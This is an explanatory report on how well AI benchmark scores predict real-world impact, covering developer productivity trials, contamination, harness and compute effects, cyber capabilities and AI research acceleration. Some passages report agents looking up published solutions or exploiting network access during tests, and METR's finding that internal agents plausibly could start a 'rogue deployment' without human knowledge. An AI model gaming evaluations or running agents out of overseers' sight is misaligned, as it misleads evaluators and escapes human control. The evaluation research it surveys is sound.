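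Leading models could already solve around half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, but in one study developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

Screen recordings showed developers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects so well that the AI could add little, and it lacked much of the unwritten knowledge they relied on. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

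#### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, but METR believes the real savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were often missing from the data.

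Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. Some developers now worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

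As AI becomes more useful, developers have more reason to keep the tasks it helps with most out of such a trial. A small measured time saving could therefore mean that AI helps little, or that it helps so much that people won't work without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, used deliberately generous guesses for the missing tasks and got a speedup of about 20%, which it didn't present as a best estimate.

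Asking people directly has problems too. In a survey published in May 2026, METR found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. March 2025 falls in the middle of the period when the first trial measured a slowdown, although the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

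### More code, but fewer extra releases

Studies of developers' output avoid the problem of asking developers to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program.

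By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes they later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a count of reversals misses undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

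It is less certain how much of the doubling came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first used AI, and doubled after about nine months of use. A trial lasting a few weeks could miss most of such a gain. The gain was also only 12% in older code, compared with 44% in projects started since 2022. This fits the slowdown in Becker and colleagues' trial, where the projects were ten years old on average.

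Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out during the study, but He and colleagues couldn't tell how much either had contributed. When they pretended a model had come out in August 2025, a month with no release, they estimated an effect as large as those of the real releases. Even detailed company records may therefore not show which update changed people's work.

In a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced what happened to the extra code, using GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The figures below combine the effects of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

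| Measure of output | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

Part of the drop comes from how the researchers measured it. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't publish software themselves. Without those agents, the fairer comparison is 140% more commits with 30% more releases, which is still a large drop. Each release could also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss.

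Demirer and colleagues then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

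### Is the ability missing, or is its effect delayed?

A high score with little practical change can mean that the model lacks the ability people inferred from the score. It can also mean that the model has the ability but something else is holding back the results. (Flawed benchmark questions can distort scores too.)

#### Training toward the test

Companies often train models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. If the grade depends only on passing tests, training doesn't directly reward clear documentation or following a project's conventions. METR suggested this as one reason why models might do better on automatically graded work than on other work. Even without cheating, a model may get better at passing tests without gaining the broader ability that people infer from its score.

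Companies may also be able to train for that ability. METR raised the possibility of using language models to judge the qualities that tests can't check. Sonnet 4.5's better code quality shows that this kind of weakness can shrink from one release to the next.

#### Leaked answers

Contamination means that a model has seen a benchmark's questions or answers in its training data. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a fraction *c* of the tasks and can solve a fraction *a* of the rest by itself. Its score is

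$$c + (1-c)a$$

If two models each solve 50% of the tasks whose answers they haven't memorized, the one that has memorized 10% of the answers scores 55%, and the one that has memorized 30% scores 65%. The ten-point gain reflects no new ability and would disappear on fresh tasks.

HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, has the same problem as SWE-bench Verified. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin argues that contamination could have raised scores on some tasks and not others, which would distort the trend as well as the level. Public solutions only create a risk of contamination, though, because a model may not have been trained on them or may not have memorized them.

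An agent can also look up an answer during the test. In several of METR's runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the human developer's published solution, and METR excluded those runs. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents exploiting network access and a project's change history. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark gives a zero to any run flagged for unfair internet use, and Cognition also keeps the tasks private. Finding an answer online is useful in everyday work, but it doesn't show that the agent could solve a problem nobody has solved.

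#### Clean tasks with automatic grading

A test can check what a program does today more easily than whether it will cause trouble later. In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The user sees the same text, but the project's maintainer wouldn't accept this code, because if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go there.

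Benchmark tasks also tend to have a setting that doesn't change while the agent works, unlike much real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, and Witkin notes that no model they tested in early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

In these cases, the agent may lack the ability or may just not be using it. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the complaints about code quality, and an agent that can correct its work after one comment from a maintainer clearly has the ability. But even a generally capable agent can't do a job that depends on a project's unwritten knowledge until somebody supplies that knowledge.

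#### Bottlenecks elsewhere in the work

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped by relying on automatic review, and the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than others to get from their first human review to acceptance. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling the extra volume.

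Demirer and colleagues describe such bottlenecks with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, so one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, let *x* be the amount of code and *h* the amount of human work, both starting at 1 and with equal weight. Finished output is then

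$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If the amount of code doubles and the human work stays the same, finished output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it would rise by 26%. Further improving the model's coding would then have almost no visible effect until people did more of the remaining work or AI took it over.

In this case the ability is already there, but its effect is smaller or later than the score suggests. The effect can grow without a new model as people learn to use the tools and companies reorganize their work. People also face different bottlenecks. Someone writing malicious software for their own use doesn't need a maintainer's approval or a large audience, so flat app downloads are weak evidence of what that person could do with the same model.

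## How much depends on the tools around the model and the people using it?

The harness, the computing budget and the user's habits can each change what a model achieves. On the same test, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to play to find out what each action does and what the goal is, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried Astra in two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's models the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features for long conversations. It keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and replaces older parts of the record with a summary when the record gets long (compaction).

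ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the score and total cost of each run, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The better harness was also cheaper at every setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the better harness with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort.

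OpenAI had already investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on these games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same pattern.

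Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The new model was still a huge improvement, but changing the harness accounted for about 37 points of the 92-point gap in those reports.

Claude Opus 5 shows a similar gap. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2%, while NVIDIA reports 100% on the public games using a research system that adds lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA warns that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the games, reasoning settings and software all differed.

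### An old harness can hide a better model

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a Princeton project to compare models under the same conditions, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, the researchers tried both a general-purpose harness and one designed for the task. Models did better with the specialized harness in 20 of 24 comparisons.

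One of these specialized harnesses, CORE-Agent, later held back a newer model. It was the standard harness for CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports what happened when the leaderboard team tried Anthropic's coding agent instead:

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
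|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored nine points lower than Opus 4.1 when both used CORE-Agent, but about 36 points higher when both used Claude Code. Keeping the old harness, CORE-Agent, to make the comparison fair would have hidden a large advance. Correcting grading errors then raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. Many of those errors had gone unnoticed because earlier agents rarely got far enough to expose them.

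The team suggested two explanations. The Claude 4.5 models might be tuned to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, might hinder stronger ones. Evidence from METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) favors the second. Opus 4.5 had about the same time horizon in Claude Code as in a very simple harness that just alternates actions and results. If the model depended on tuning for Claude Code, one would expect Claude Code to give it an advantage in METR's test too.

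### Most changes of harness matter less

Large differences in results between harnesses aren't typical. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the result on 13% of problems in the median comparison, the same share as running the same harness again. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 problems in every run, whichever harness it used.

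Some pairings of harness and model did differ. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't let the model continue after a response hit the length limit. But OpenCode led one of the others by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a bigger reversal on 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands and 19 in another called PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can leave the agent waiting until the task ends. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands. Running GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in a third harness, where it scored lower.

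Studies that compare many combinations of model and harness mostly find that the model matters more. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), a test on medical tasks, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in results and the harness for 12%. Another 12% came from how well particular models and harnesses suited each other, and the remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

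These results suggest that the choice of harness matters most when one lacks something the task needs. An agent learning an unfamiliar game has to remember what it has tried, so it does very badly if it loses its earlier reasoning. Fixing a small bug requires remembering less, so most competent harnesses are good enough.

It is less clear whether better models depend less on their harness. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the advantage of OpenHands over a minimal harness on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted the same pattern for general-assistant tasks but found that Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model tested, gained the most from elaborate harnesses on the harder questions. Its accuracy varied by 28 points between harnesses when runs that failed because of a software fault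 were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. The simplest harness also had different tools, which may explain some of the difference.

### Computing time, extra attempts and teams

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On cybersecurity tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

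Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones did. As a result, the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A test with a low limit can make a new model look like a minor update because it stops the model before its advantage appears.

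Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI concludes that more computing helps most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

Higher reasoning effort doesn't always improve accuracy either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is a little too strong because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would go each way, so the result mainly shows that extra reasoning didn't reliably improve these models' accuracy. It doesn't contradict AISI's findings, because the "high" setting for the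 Claude models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, while AISI varied the total budget for a task by millions.

#### Several attempts

An agent can also spend its budget on several attempts at the same task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt, three independent attempts give a 78% chance that at least one is correct. But a person or program still has to identify a correct attempt, and picking one at random leaves the success rate at 40%. A checker that finds a correct attempt 80% of the time when there is one would raise the rate to 63%. Extra attempts are therefore most useful for tasks with a reliable test, such as getting a program to run.

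#### Teams of agents

Several agents can divide a task or check one another's work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. (These are relative changes, so a single agent's 30% would become about 54% after an 80.8% gain.)

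Agents in a team have to use part of their computing budget for messages, and the messages leave out some of the information each agent has. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. But the equal budgets limit what the study can show about practical use, because a company that can afford ten agents doesn't have to give each of them a tenth of the computing.

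### The same model can change after release

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in its software:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the product respond faster. It reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
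- On April 16, it added an instruction to write less. One of Anthropic's tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

Like the problem with the ARC-AGI-3 harness, the bug made the model lose track of its own thinking. Neither Anthropic's tests nor everyday use by its staff reproduced the problems at first. The problems didn't affect developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, so an outside benchmark run that way would have missed them.

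Changes to the harness, the software around a model, can also improve results, and they are easy to miss because there is no new model to announce or evaluate. Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench almost doubled when researchers changed the harness.

### How much freedom do people give agents?

People also affect what an agent achieves by deciding how long to let it work before they step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured this in Claude Code by timing each turn, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

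The rise was smooth across model releases. If better models alone had caused it, Anthropic would have expected a jump at each launch. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

Other things could produce the same trend. Anthropic mentions growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to Claude Code. A better model could also cause a smooth rise if people took weeks to discover what it could do, as may have happened with Opus 4.5. A long turn isn't necessarily productive, because a slow or stuck agent also takes longer. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users had doubled and people had gone back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

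Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours is measured in human working time, so the gap between it and 45 minutes isn't good evidence of unused ability either. If the model worked five times as fast as a human, a 45-minute turn would cover almost four hours of human work.

The behavior of experienced users is more informative. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%, which suggests that they were watching the work instead of approving every action. If newcomers could safely do the same, they could get more from the same model. But people who keep using the product may have differed from the start, for example by having tasks that suit it better. Some caution is also sensible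 when mistakes have serious consequences. A better test of the overhang would randomly give some users more permissive default settings, then compare the quality of users' finished work.

### Can a strong harness overstate what people get?

Barring leaked answers or cheating, a low score in a weak harness is a lower bound on the model's capability, which may be much higher. AISI recommends measuring performance at several budgets and treating the result as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test stops. Even a well-funded evaluator can't try every harness, and someone may build a better one after the model's release, which is one reason for safety tests to leave a margin for capability they missed.

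An elaborate test can also overstate what ordinary users will get from a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests that gave agents up to 30 million tokens and let them submit as many as 999 answers per task. Few people would pay for that much computing or read through that many answers. Most Claude Code users kept the default effort setting after Anthropic lowered it.

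Astra's 99.9% is a poor example of this problem, because the better harness cost less and used features available to any developer. The figure could still mislead people about how useful the model is in general. TNW notes that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, the same as the model it replaced.

A test in the product's default settings better shows what most customers will get this month. A test with a large budget is more relevant to someone with money and a strong motive, though other users can get the same results as prices fall. Processing 50 million input tokens with Claude Opus cost $750 before Anthropic cut its price in November 2025, and $250 afterward.

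## Do general scores give warning of dangerous abilities?

A well-funded attacker needs a model that is good at breaking into computers, regardless of how it scores on medicine or visual puzzles. AI companies' safety policies give special attention to a few dangerous abilities, including carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. Models improved unusually fast at both during 2026, so we now have some evidence on whether a general capability index would have given warning.

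### Claude Mythos Preview and cybersecurity

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. It gave access only to selected organizations, which used the model to secure their software under a program called Project Glasswing.

Mythos Preview also stood out on general tests. Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a sudden step at Mythos. But in *Claude Mythos #3* he argues that the model was in line with the trend, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models, though he thought it had crossed a threshold in cybersecurity.

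A general index would therefore have shown in April that Anthropic had made a large advance, but not that the advance mattered most in cybersecurity.

Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, is a better example of a headline score that gave no warning. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, describes the model as a notable jump in cyber capabilities. It scored a tenth of a point lower than its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified, but five points higher on the Epoch index.

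#### Exploiting flaws

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then exploit it, which means using the flaw to do something the owner doesn't allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on each skill separately.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single index, using a modified version of its general method. In April, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), at a level the trend would have reached in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

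Even a test of the right ability can hide a large advance if it is too easy. Some people had dismissed the alarm about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on many cyber tests. Epoch found that many of these tests were nearly saturated. It also found that some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and not from the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. The gap between the models became clear on two newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

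Epoch also had to estimate the maximum achievable score on some tests. ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws, but its designers thought only 60% to 70% of them allowed the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, so a model that succeeded on half the flaws would score 77%. Using any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

On CyScenarioBench, where an agent has to complete an entire operation, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, reached 36.7%.

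On Cooling Tower, a simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. Epoch couldn't include this result in its cyber index because AISI hadn't published how far Mythos Preview got on average. Ten failures don't prove that a model lacks the ability, since a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one case in 20.

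AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on individual hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Gains at each step would produce this pattern, because they compound over the course of an attack. AISI has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023 and saw Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

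The simulated networks were vulnerable ones. A news report by Quinn emphasizes that AISI couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

#### Finding flaws

Mythos Preview's improvement at finding flaws is harder to measure, because Epoch knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for this skill. Epoch instead looked at records of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations. The number recorded rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May.

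The rise could reflect spending as much as ability. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program without a hint, so AISLE's result doesn't settle the question.

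The organizations that used Mythos Preview had mixed experiences. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those tools.

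Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms could still matter a great deal. If a person needs an hour to check each report, confirming a flaw takes ten hours on average when one report in ten is correct, but two hours when half are. The same team could then confirm five times as many flaws, even if the model missed as many as before.

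### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters. Anthropic could limit who used Mythos Preview, but nobody can restrict a model that people have already downloaded. The lag between closed and open models therefore indicates how long defenders have before an ability becomes freely available.

Open models appear closer to closed models on general scores than on cyber tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 16 finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

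These two figures aren't strictly comparable. They are seven weeks apart, and a single strong release in that time could have narrowed the gap. Raschka's comparison also leaves out closed models that the public can't use, such as Mythos Preview, and including them could lengthen the lag.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones. This difference is about as large as the one between Raschka's figure and Epoch's. It may arise because developers of open models train more closely toward public tests.

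A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. If open models trail by *G* points and the best closed models gain *v* points a year, the lag in months is roughly

$$12 \times \frac{G}{v}$$

Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on its general index since January 2026, which it converts to a lag of four months. That implies closed models were gaining about 24 points a year. At the earlier pace of about 15 points a year, the same gap would have been a lag of more than six months. Open models can therefore seem to be catching up when the gap is measured in months, even if the gap in capability stays the same.

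Epoch's general and cyber figures make a fairer comparison, although one is an average since January and the other dates from October. They suggest that a general index somewhat overstates how close open models are to closed ones in cybersecurity. But both figures fall within the range given in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

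A model can be months behind the leading models and still be dangerous. Epoch reported in late October that the open model GLM 5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits used flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed, but the fixes hadn't yet reached users.

### How fast was AI research at Anthropic?

If AI makes AI research faster, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than past trends suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to find out whether this was already happening. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

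According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff produced the estimate by working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

The main public evidence is AECI, which is itself a general index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

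Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from these figures that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast.

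#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. The redactions covered estimates of progress in training methods, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

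Outsiders can check the AECI arithmetic more easily than METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

Anthropic's public statements were less alarming than its private ones. In August, it said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

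The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

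#### Why public releases showed so little

Kinniment and colleagues reported later in November that public models were improving rapidly too. But a chart of Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models on METR's chart make this explanation much harder to defend. Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, which Anthropic had already published, to about 1.9.

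The chart may still contain a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that a step at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump from building a larger model may not happen again soon, while gains from faster growth accumulate. We can't tell which description is right from a few unreleased models from one company.

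Many informed outsiders had expected much less. In forecasts published less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues estimated less than a 4% chance, even under their most aggressive model, that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November.

#### A doubled rate may hide a larger change

AI systems get better partly because companies use more computing to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose a share *s* of the earlier progress came from more computing. If total progress doubles while computing grows at its old rate, better methods must supply the whole increase. They then have to improve faster by a factor of

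$$\frac{2 - s}{1 - s}$$

This is 2.5 if computing supplied a third of the earlier progress and 3 if it supplied half, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable.

Researchers also need computing to test their ideas, so speeding up their work doesn't speed up discoveries by the same amount. In a simple economic model where labor and computing for experiments are equally important, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much research labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra therefore estimates that AI had to multiply research labor by roughly 4 to 9 to double overall progress, and possibly by more now that the easiest improvements are gone.

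In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12, but self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February case on automated research for relying on a staff survey that provided little information about the level of risk. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the simple model. But if its general reasoning is right, a modest change in the slope of a capability index could accompany a very large change in how much research AI does.

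### The lag between internal capability and release

A company can use a model for research, or have it stolen, before releasing it. For this reason, a January 2025 post listed in METR's *Updates* argued against relying on tests done just before release. In 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

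No public index can include a model that outsiders haven't tested. If a company's best model gains *v* points a year and the company waits *m* months before releasing each advance, the public record is behind by about

$$\frac{vm}{12}$$

According to dprkay, Anthropic's AECI scores were recently rising by about 29 points a year. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. A three-month release delay would hide almost 4 points of progress at the earlier rate and more than 7 at the recent one. So if progress speeds up and companies keep the same release schedule, outsiders fall further behind.

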